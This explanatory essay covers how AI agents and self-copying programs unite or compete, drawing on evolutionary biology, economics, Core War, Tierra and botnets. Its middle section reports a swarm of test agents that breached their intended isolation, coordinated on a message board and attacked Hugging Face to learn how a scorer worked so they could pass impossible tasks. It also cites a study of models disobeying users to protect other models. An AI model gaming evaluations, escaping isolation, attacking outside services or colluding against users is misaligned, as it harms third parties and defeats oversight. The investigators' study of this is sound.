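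In fencing, one half of a distributed system disables the other, and in a two-machine cluster the faster machine wins. Designers added fencing to keep the system whole, and both halves have the same job, even though it looks like war from outside. An attack by one part of a network on another is therefore weak evidence that their goals differ. If their goals did differ, though, each half could use fencing as a weapon and would have a reason to use it first.

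### How identical copies become different

The two halves of a split database end up with different records, but when a group of AI agents splits, the agents may also start to behave differently. Two instances of one model start with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to what it reads. But each instance's behavior also depends on its instructions, the messages it has received, the notes it has saved, and usually some random choice of words.

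Suppose two instances manage data centres in Ireland and Singapore, and both have the instruction "keep the service running". The link between them fails for a week. The cooling breaks down in Ireland, and the instance there writes itself a note never to run the machines above 70 per cent of capacity. Demand rises sharply in Singapore, and the instance there writes itself a note to accept every job. If somebody then asks both to take on a large job, the Irish instance refuses and the Singapore instance agrees, although their weights and original instruction are still identical.

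At this stage an engineer can read the notes and remove the difference. If the owner then trains each instance on its own week of experience, their weights will differ too. That difference is spread across a huge number of small changes, so nobody can find it just by reading a file.

To check whether two copies of a database have diverged or one is merely behind, engineers have each copy count the changes it has received from each location. If the Irish copy has 12 Irish changes and 7 from Singapore, while the Singapore copy has 9 Irish changes and 7 of its own, then Singapore is only behind and can catch up. If Singapore instead has 9 Irish changes and 10 of its own, each copy has changes the other lacks, and someone has to merge them. Engineers can use this method to tell whether two agents have read different things, but not whether they now want different things.

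Recent experiments suggest that copies can quickly take on different roles but also remain alike in important ways. A few of He and colleagues' identical agents became hubs, while the Llama agents in Riedl's guessing game mostly kept adjusting their guesses in step. But both experiments gave the agents a shared task, so they provide little evidence of how far copies would diverge if they worked for different owners for months.

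The similarities between copies affect safety as well as unity. If a flaw in the shared weights makes one copy misread a certain kind of message, the others will probably misread it too, even after months in different jobs. Two rivals descended from one model could therefore disagree about what to do and still make the same mistakes.

### Two halves with the same goal

A technical split does not by itself turn the two halves into rivals, but they may still interfere with each other because neither knows what the other is doing. Suppose a forecasting system has a budget of $100 when its link fails, and each half spends $80 on extra computing. Together they overspend by $60, although both are trying to produce the same forecast. A limit of $50 for each half, agreed before the break, would prevent this, but a half that ran short could not use money the other did not need. Banks accept a similar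 compromise when a cash machine loses its connection. The machine allows withdrawals up to a limit, and the bank sorts out any overdraft later.

When the link returns, the two halves of the forecasting system have good reason to reunite. Each has information and machines that the other can use, and either can let the other take charge without loss. They may have to discard some work, but they have no reason to fight over whose.

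That reasoning fails if their shared instruction is "keep your own data centre running", because the half that hands over control may then be unable to follow it. Promises to outsiders can also cause conflict. If each half has promised the same machine to a different customer, merging their records will reveal the problem, but they still can't keep both promises.

Trust may be a harder problem. At GitHub, one team of engineers had authority over both coasts and could decide which history to keep. Two halves of an intelligent network might have no one with that authority. After a long separation, each would have to judge whether the other still had the original goal, since someone might have retrained it or broken into it. Even a half that cared only about the shared goal could refuse to reunite, or even shut the other off, if it wrongly believed the other had changed.

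## How separate agents come to act as one

When a system splits in two, both halves start with the same goal and the same records up to the split. Agents built by different people for different purposes may share neither, and each would need a reason to give up its independence. Evolution has joined independent things into one several times. Copies of one program should unite more easily because they start out alike. Capable agents or their owners might also pool control on purpose.

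### How parts became individuals

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, is the best-known account of how evolution combined separate agents into one. Molecules that had copied themselves separately came to share a compartment, and separate genes joined into chromosomes. Bacteria that lived inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in an animal cell. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi. The solitary ancestors of ants, honeybees and some other species gave rise to colonies in which most members never breed.

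After many of these transitions, things that had once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of something larger. A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell and live as a bacterium again, because most of its genes have moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared. Losing the ability to reproduce independently is a stricter test of union than cooperation. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste cooperate, but either might still find another partner.

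Parts that join can specialise, and the whole can then do things that no part could do alone. But as Heylighen pointed out, natural selection within the group favours parts that take without giving. So to explain a transition, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had to explain both the benefits of the finished whole and why selfish parts did not wreck the group at the start.

Much of the answer is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

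r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. The cells of a human body all descend from one fertilised egg, so r between them is 1, apart from new mutations. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells it supports carry the same genes.

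Kinship is not always enough, and living things have other ways to restrain parts that cheat.

| Parts | How a part could cheat | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in one cell | Copy itself faster than the other genes | A chromosome ties the genes together, so the cell copies them all once per division |
| Mitochondria | Multiply faster than the rest and crowd them out | In most animals only the mother passes them on, so those in one body are nearly identical |
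| Genes competing to enter eggs and sperm | Get into more than a fair half of them | Genes elsewhere that lose by this evolve to suppress the cheat |
| Worker honeybees | Lay eggs of their own | Other workers eat most of those eggs |
| Cells in a body | Divide without limit | Damaged cells stop dividing or kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of the others |

Cancer develops when the restraints in the last row fail. A cell picks up mutations that let it keep dividing despite signals to stop. Its descendants compete with healthy cells for space and nutrients, and those that divide fastest or best evade the immune system leave the most descendants. Their evolutionary success may kill the body, and they usually die with it. A few cancers have escaped this fate, including one that passes between dogs as living cells and has outlived the dog it began in by thousands of years.

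Larger bodies have more cells that could turn cancerous, yet elephants do not get more cancer than people do. This may be partly because elephants have about twenty copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. If a similar rule held for networks, a larger union of agents would need more policing than a smaller one.

Cancer also shows that a threat to a union can come from within. A tumour descends from a cell that once worked normally. The equivalent in an intelligent network would be an instance whose goals changed through retraining or a fault, and which then used the network's machines for itself. Designers have an advantage over evolution because they can quickly give a thousand agents the same goal. But the biological problem returns if the agents vary and those that take more for themselves are also copied more often.

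### Copies that give themselves up

A brain emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, and people could copy it like a file. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, by which he meant groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

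Suppose a firm spends a year training one emulated engineer, saves the result, and runs a thousand copies. It gets a thousand trained engineers but pays to train only one. If a copy becomes exhausted or disloyal, the firm can delete it and start another from the saved file. This is expensive if copies resist deletion, but not if they care more about the group than about their own survival. A firm whose copies put the group first could do the same work for less money, buy more machines with the savings, and run still more copies. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala trace most of a superorganism's advantages to this ease of duplicating minds and keeping the ones with useful traits.

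Hamilton's measure of relatedness, r, is 1 between exact copies, so a gene-like program would do best if each copy sacrificed itself whenever the others gained more than it lost. But r doesn't measure what minds care about. Identical twins also have an r of 1, and they don't usually volunteer to die for each other. An emulation of an ordinary person would presumably fear death as much as that person did. Shulman's argument could still hold, because it requires very few exceptions. If one person in a million were willing to die for their copies, firms could copy that person a million times and ignore everyone else.

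In a talk at Oxford the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects. A developer of such programs would not have to search for a willing individual, because it could train a model to be willing.

But copies diverge as they gain different experience, and they may disagree about what the group should do, as the instances in Ireland and Singapore did. The firm could restore every copy from the saved file each night, but it would lose whatever the copies had learned that day. A superorganism would have to balance unity against learning, and the best balance might differ from one job to another.

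The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, treated Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But loyalty within groups does not make the groups loyal to one another. In southern Europe, Argentine ants from nests thousands of kilometres apart treat each other as nestmates, so one supercolony extends along most of the coast from Italy to north-western Spain. Where its workers meet those of a second supercolony, in Catalonia, they fight to the death. Two firms that each ran a superorganism could end up in the same position, leaving the network with far fewer but much more powerful rivals. Shulman thought that well-coordinated superorganisms might be more likely to override human values, but might also make it easier to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

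### Pooling control on purpose

Agents can also unite because they benefit from it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, argued in a 2019 LessWrong post that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would drastically increase economies of scale. He used AGI to mean AI that can do the work people now do in companies, including running them.

Dai began with the fact that many industries favour large companies. One reason is that a large company can spread a fixed cost, such as designing a chip, over more sales. Another is that two monopolies in a supply chain can earn more if they merge. Suppose a data centre spends $20 to provide an hour of computing and sells it to an AI service, which resells it to the public. At a price of p dollars, the public buys 100 − p hours a day. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, the data centre charges the service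 $60, the service charges the public $80, and they sell 20 hours a day. The data centre earns $800 and the service earns $400. If they merge, the best price is $60 and they sell 40 hours a day. Together they earn $1,600, which is $400 more than before, and the public pays less per hour.

Companies nevertheless stop growing at some point, which Dai attributed to the cost of coordinating people. Managers have to monitor employees, employees hide bad news, and departments fight over budgets. These costs grow faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or distrust each other, and a thousand employees form 499,500. A company that employed only copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same person, would avoid almost all the costs that come from people wanting different things. Dai therefore expected such companies to grow much larger than today's. If efficiency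 were all that mattered, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. A country that put its whole economy under one AGI might then outcompete countries that refused to.

One objection to Dai's argument follows from Ronald Coase's explanation of company size in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A company does a job itself when that costs less than finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing a contract. Dai's argument is about the cost of doing work inside a company, but AGI could also make contracts between companies much cheaper to write and check. If the cost of contracting fell faster than the cost of working in-house, companies might shrink.

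Another objection is that agents who want the same thing can still know different things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never gather all the local and fast-changing knowledge that prices bring together. Copies of an AGI could report more fully and honestly than people do, which weakens Hayek's argument, but delays would still make it hard for a distant coordinator to act on recent information. A single controller would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and a flaw in one copy would probably be in all of them.

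Dai's argument also assumes that copies can already be made reliably loyal. People who would lose power in a merger have reason to block it even if it would make the economy more productive. The argument is therefore strongest for a single owner who already controls many agents, and much weaker for a world with many owners. Rival agents might still agree to combine their goals in a permanent merger, but they would first have to trust one another's promises.

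In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, count collectives of AGI agents as one of four routes to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. Drawing on List and Pettit, they suggest that agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals different from those of their members. People might design these groups, or the groups might emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

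Genewein and colleagues also explain why AI groups might need less hierarchy than human ones. A human chief executive cannot talk to fifty thousand employees, so information passes through layers of managers, but an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to all of them. That would make central control more practical. They still expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations, and do not predict that central control will prevail over markets.

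Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to two things. Many people can work at the same time, and people with different specialities can achieve things together that a uniform group cannot. Copies of one model clearly have the first advantage, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how far the copies can have the second, even if each has its own instructions. They say specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, and the gains often come from parallel work.

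The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that a union of copies could be a greater mind, not just a faster one, provided that the copies first have different facts or roles.

In biology, specialisation can also lead to more specialisation. It saves resources that can support a larger group, and a larger group has room for new specialities. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AI agents might improve themselves in this way, but they see arguments for and against it playing a major part.

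### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

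The agents had a common problem. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks still wanted to pass, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running the check they feared, which made much of the swarm's work unnecessary.

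The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board, set up about five hours before this one, never became as popular. About ten hours after the first request, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

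This successor became the most prominent coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Still, the swarm seems to have been much more loosely arranged than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* described. While it was active, the successor sent only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20 per cent on 9 July and had dropped to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing most of the attack. These shares are rough estimates, because the investigators had to compare two ways of counting assignments.

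Most agents also seem to have joined the attack for their own reasons. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and could assign each one several motives. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the first figure is much larger than the other two.

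### Volunteers and rules

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. Agents that had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to see were also good candidates. They called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did next.

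One early volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Later, a poisoned agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter replied that the experiment would "save hundreds" and asked the agent to honour its commitment. The agent appears to have given in, although the investigators could not confirm that it went ahead.

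These cases look like the self-sacrifice that Shulman described, but most of the volunteers believed they had little left to lose. In Hamilton's rule, c was close to zero, so even slight concern for the others could be enough to make them volunteer. An agent with more at stake backed out of a kind of risky experiment that it had been the first to propose and that several others had already tried. It prepared the experiment when its turn came, but removed it minutes before submitting its work because it decided that the danger to its task outweighed what anyone would learn.

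The agents also developed rules for sharing things that several of them depended on. An agent could become the "owner" of a file or a project. Agents used HOLD to ask the others to wait before changing something, and STOP to tell them to stop what they were doing. An agent planning a risky step could announce it and give the rest a chance to VETO it.

At times these rules worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was allowed to replace the file. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and left it in charge. In another case, an agent asked permission to email a real person for access to some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as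 social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

### Quarrels, impostors and the end of the runs

At other times the rules failed. One agent discovered that somebody had changed its project despite its HOLD, so a job it had scheduled would now run the wrong thing. It suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious, and decided to reverse the changes and post a VETO. Another agent proposed a risky action, allowed about forty seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. A third noted that many others were ignoring a HOLD but obeyed it anyway.

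The board had no referee to settle such disputes and no punishment for breaking a rule. An agent that ignored a HOLD risked little more than an angry message, whereas honeybee workers destroy the eggs of a worker that cheats.

It was also easy to post under another agent's name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally done this and set off an unintended action. Another worried that somebody might do it deliberately. Some agents then began to attach cryptographic signatures to important messages, so others could check whether the same agent had written them all. At least 19 agents adopted the scheme and sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

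Agents occasionally showed self-interest too. One considered keeping a discovery off the board until it had finished using it, partly to keep the rest of the swarm from getting in its way. Agents also made a few explicit trades, in which one offered a service in return for the same service. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that the classifier had identified as the attack's main coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

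It is impossible to tell how much the loss of its coordinators contributed to the swarm's collapse, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same moment and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Other agents also took on the coordinating role. One of the main coordinators on 13 July was the agent that posted the first signed message, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too. Like a company, the organisation could outlast its members, at least for a few days, because its messages and customs stayed on the board.

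### One agent or an alliance

By List and Pettit's standard, the whole swarm was not an agent, or was one only to a small degree. It had widely shared aims and could sometimes act on them together, but it had no regular way to turn conflicting judgements into one decision. Some small teams came closer to meeting the standard, such as the one that replaced its missing file after a countdown.

It also fails the test that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions suggest, because each agent still had its own task, budget and result. Agents could ignore the board, and a small fraction did stay focused on their own tasks. So "alliance" is the better word for members that faced the same obstacle, where a general way around it would have helped nearly all of them.

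A shared obstacle only partly explains the cooperation. If one agent out of 1,200 stops contributing, its own chance of success hardly changes, and it saves its whole budget for its own task. Purely self-interested agents would therefore be tempted to read the board and contribute nothing. Yet the agents in the swarm mostly shared what they found, even when it could no longer help them.

The agents probably came to act as one partly because they were so alike. About 95 per cent were instances of a single internal research model at OpenAI, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to understand out of context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes within hours of each other.

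Training may be another reason. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and this could have carried over to strangers on a message board. Other companies' models seem to have the same tendency. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study from Berkeley, found that all eight leading models tested would disobey a user's instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to protect it.

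The swarm's records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and it made errors that they did not catch for some time. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The judgements about the agents' motives and teamwork are therefore less reliable than the number of messages, which is secure.

The swarm was also an easy test of the agents' goodwill, because one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. Even the agent that found its HOLD overwritten was quarrelling with others that shared its goal. In a later experiment, agents with clashing goals fought a turf war.

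## How self-copying programs compete for a network's machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to compete, but when programs copy themselves from machine to machine, each copy competes for memory and processor time. These programs need no goals or intelligence to compete, so they are the simplest case of rivals dividing a network or driving each other out.

### Two programs and room for a hundred copies

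Ecologists describe competition between two species with the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which work equally well for two self-copying programs:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) ÷ K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) ÷ K₂]

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of copies of programs 1 and 2, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change over time t. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are how fast each program multiplies when the network is almost empty. The carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of copies the network could support if the other program were absent. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much of program 1's room one copy of program 2 takes up, compared with one more copy of program 1. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the corresponding effect of program 1 on program 2. The number of copies of a program increases when the square bracket in its equation is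 positive and decreases when it is negative.

Suppose both carrying capacities are 100, the growth rates are equal, and both coefficients are 0.5, perhaps because one program mostly needs memory and the other mostly needs processor time. The numbers stop changing when each program has N copies and N + 0.5N = 100, so both settle near 67. A head start doesn't change this result. If program 1 already has 100 copies and program 2 has only one, the bracket for program 2 is 1 − (1 + 50) ÷ 100 = 0.49, which is positive, so program 2 multiplies.

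Now suppose both coefficients are 1.5, perhaps because each program deletes the other wherever it finds it. The bracket for a single newcomer is 1 − (1 + 150) ÷ 100 = −0.51, so the newcomer dies out. The two programs could balance at 40 copies each, but any difference between their numbers would upset the balance. At 45 copies against 35, the brackets are 0.025 and −0.025, so the larger population grows and the smaller one shrinks until one program has 100 copies and the other has none.

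| Effect of 2 on 1 (α₁₂) | Effect of 1 on 2 (α₂₁) | Result when both capacities are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both settle near 67 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Whichever starts ahead eliminates the other, if they multiply at the same rate |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Program 1 eliminates program 2, even from far behind |
| 1 | 1 | Any division that adds up to 100 can persist until something disturbs it |

The last row covers two programs that need exactly the same things. Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species that compete for the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely at constant numbers, because any small advantage will eventually decide the contest. If program 1 leaves 1 per cent more copies per generation than program 2, an even split becomes 99 to 1 after about 460 generations. That would take more than ten thousand years for elephants, but less than eight hours for programs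 that copy themselves once a minute.

The principle has limits. A sample of seawater can contain dozens of species of plankton that live on the same few nutrients. Conditions may change before the stronger competitor has displaced the weaker one, or a predator may eat whichever species is most common. A weak competitor can also survive by reaching empty places first. When two similar species coexist, an ecologist can always suppose that their needs differ in some way nobody has noticed, which makes the principle hard to refute. It is most useful as a reason to look for what lets competitors coexist.

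### Core War, with human and artificial authors

Programmers staged such contests long before the Internet. In 1961 three of them at Bell Labs, an American research laboratory, invented Darwin, a game in which programs competed to destroy each other in shared memory. The game lasted a few weeks, until one of the three, Robert Morris, wrote a program that nobody could beat.

Core War, which D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984, has lasted much longer. Players write short programs called warriors, which take turns running one instruction at a time in a simulated computer. The memory is usually a ring of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code. Each of a warrior's processes ends if it runs an instruction called DAT, and the warrior loses when it has no processes left.

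Some warriors scatter DATs across the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking. Copiers tend to outlast scatterers, searchers tend to beat copiers, and scatterers tend to beat searchers, as in rock, paper, scissors. This helps explain why no program has ended the game the way Morris's program ended Darwin. But the game's variety has also depended on human players, who kept entering new warriors to beat the current favourites.

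In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) gave the players' job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to keep up with other evolving species. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrote warriors, and the simulator tested them against the winners of all previous rounds. The best warrior then joined the list of opponents.

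The scoring rewarded both survival and killing. A fight between two warriors was worth two points, awarded evenly over time and shared by the warriors still running. A warrior that killed its opponent halfway through would therefore score 1.5 points, and its opponent 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a simpler version, with one round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Warriors the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 per cent of the human-written ones on average. Those it produced through repeated rewriting and testing beat or tied with 96.3 per cent between them, but each was a specialist, and on average a single warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent.

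Kumar and colleagues then ran the full contest 96 times, each with a different starting warrior. Over the rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one beat about 80 per cent of them. The champions of separate runs also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, though their code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and visible only in the combined results of many runs. The fitted trend implied that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

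So the variety of code lasted and the variety of behaviour shrank slightly. The experiment's design protected variety, so neither result shows that it would have survived without that protection. Within each round, the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, which stopped a strong type from crowding out the rest, and defeated champions stayed on as opponents. When new warriors had to face up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 per cent. Keeping old opponents therefore made it harder for a strategy to succeed merely because newer warriors had lost the ability to beat it.

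### Parasites in Tierra

In Core War, people or a language model supply the new programs. The biologist Tom Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wanted programs that would evolve by themselves. He pointed out that Core War programs, computer viruses and worms can copy themselves but do not evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Some versions of Core War's language had ten basic instructions, but attaching different numbers to them gave about 100 billion possible instructions. Ray designed a virtual computer, Tierra, whose language had 32 instructions and no attached numbers, so a random change was more likely to produce something that worked. He kept the programs inside Tierra partly because evolving programs might be hard to eradicate if they spread to real computers.

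Tierra's memory usually had room for 60,000 instructions. Each program, or "creature", had its own processor, and the processors took turns running briefly. Ray treated processor time as energy and memory as space. A creature could write only to its own block of memory and the space it reserved for its offspring, so it could not overwrite its neighbours' code, as programs could in Core War. It could still read and run that code. When the memory filled up, the system removed creatures, generally starting with the oldest. Random errors occasionally changed the creatures' code.

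Ray started with a single ancestor of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Its descendants soon included parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Parasites had little more than half as much code to copy as the ancestor, but they could reproduce only near a host and would die out if they eliminated every host. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved later and took processor time from parasites that tried to use their code. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest creature to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, while the largest had more than 23,000.

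If all the creatures had only raced to copy themselves, the shortest and fastest would probably have taken over. Parasites complicated the contest, because they gave other creatures a way to live and hosts had to defend against them as well as compete for room. But Ray, in *Evolution of Complexity*, reports that after a long period of rich evolution Tierra always reached a permanent standstill. Nothing importantly new evolved after that, though a single creature had not necessarily won.

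Around 2000, Ray tried to escape it by running Tierra across many computers on a network. The program ran in the background and paused whenever somebody was using the machine, so the available processor time varied by place and by hour. He hoped that creatures would adapt to this variety. The first creature had ten parts that ran at the same time, which he called cells. Two cells each copied half the code. The other eight each collected information from a different machine, and together they worked out where best to send the creature's offspring.

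After the creatures had evolved for a time, two kinds of cell shared the work that those eight cells had done. This raised the number of cell types from two to three, which Ray considered a first sign of the growth in complexity he was looking for. The increase was modest, and it was in variety within a creature, so we can't infer from it whether several kinds of creature could share the network for long. Ray wrote that there was no evidence yet on whether digital evolution could approach what evolution had done in living things.

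### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote his first creature by hand, but the main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with no self-copying programs. It used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program, and separated them again. Either half could change the other during the run, and nothing in the system rewarded copying.

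In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one working replicator to a random soup, it spread in only 22 per cent of short runs. When a lone replicator is first joined to another program, it has about an even chance of being the second half, and the program in the first half may then destroy it before it runs.

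Variety lasted longer when programs could interact only with their neighbours. If any of a million programs could interact with any other, a successful replicator would need about twenty doublings to spread everywhere. On a square grid of the same size, it would have to advance across a thousand rows, which gives other replicators time to establish themselves elsewhere. Several kinds coexisted and competed on such grids. In a version using the programming language Forth, slightly different replicators still shared the grid after 20,000 steps.

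But a better design could also replace an established group entirely. In another version, random programs ran on a simulated Z80, a 1970s processor. Several early replicators spread across the grid and coexisted for a while, until programs that copied themselves more robustly displaced them all. Differences in detail lasted more easily than differences in basic design, because a clearly better way of copying could spread wherever the old one had.

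In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator arose in billions of steps, so competition did not begin. A replicator that the researchers wrote by hand usually took over quickly, but the shortest they could write was 60 characters long, which may be too long to appear by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs ran together and modified each other. A later paper from the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), disputes this. It used a test that could recognise a replicator before it spread. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Generating purely random programs took about 29 million, but only 450,000 when half the characters were instructions. Random search could therefore find replicators faster than the soup did, provided the researchers chose the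 mix of characters well.

A self-copying program can arise by chance, but it can take over only if it can meet and overwrite other programs. Knierim and colleagues also found that when they blocked complicated combinations of copied code, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup.

### Malware that removes malware

Real networks have also had such contests, involving worms (programs that spread from computer to computer without help) and other malicious software. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster infected large numbers of Windows computers. Within days, another worm, Welchia, was deleting Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch, though its traffic overwhelmed some networks. The following year, the Netsky worm removed two rivals, Bagle and MyDoom, from computers it infected, and the programmers behind Netsky and Bagle traded insults in their code.

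By 2016 self-copying programs were often competing to build botnets, which are collections of hijacked devices that somebody controls remotely. Mirai took over routers, security cameras and similar devices, removed some rival malware from them, and made it harder for other malware to get in. Such behaviour raises a competition coefficient, because each device Mirai holds harms a rival more than it would if Mirai merely occupied it. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about cybercrime, Mirai quickly outcompeted all other botnets of its kind. Its creators then leaked the code, and other criminals used it to build new rival botnets.

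Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code, competed with Rapper Bot for devices until August 2025, when American authorities charged Rapper Bot's alleged operator and seized its control servers. The hijacked devices were still vulnerable, and Roland Dobbins of the security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets divided them up. He said a cleaned device would generally be infected again within minutes of being plugged back in. Hamid, in *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Aisuru got more than a quarter of the 95,000 freed devices. By September, Aisuru had about 300,000 devices in total.

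The competition equations show why this was likely. When both coefficients are 0.5, removing one program eliminates half the copies, but the other then grows from 67 copies to 100, so the total ends up only a quarter lower. If the programs need nearly the same machines, so that both coefficients are 0.9, they start with about 53 copies each and the total falls from 105 to 100. Nobody has measured these coefficients for Aisuru and Rapper Bot, but when any two botnets use the same devices, removing one does not change the carrying capacity. That capacity falls only if people repair or replace the devices.

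In March 2026 police disrupted four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks*. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig warned in SC Media that the operation had given defenders time but had not fixed the underlying problem.

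The four large botnets could have existed at the same time even if exclusion worked. KimWolf and JackSkid could infect devices that firewalls usually hide, so they may have coexisted with the others partly by using different machines. Some of the botnets may also have had the same owner, and so had no need to compete. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* calls KimWolf the successor of Aisuru, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that Aisuru's owners were believed to operate several botnets.

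### Whether the rivalry belongs to the programs

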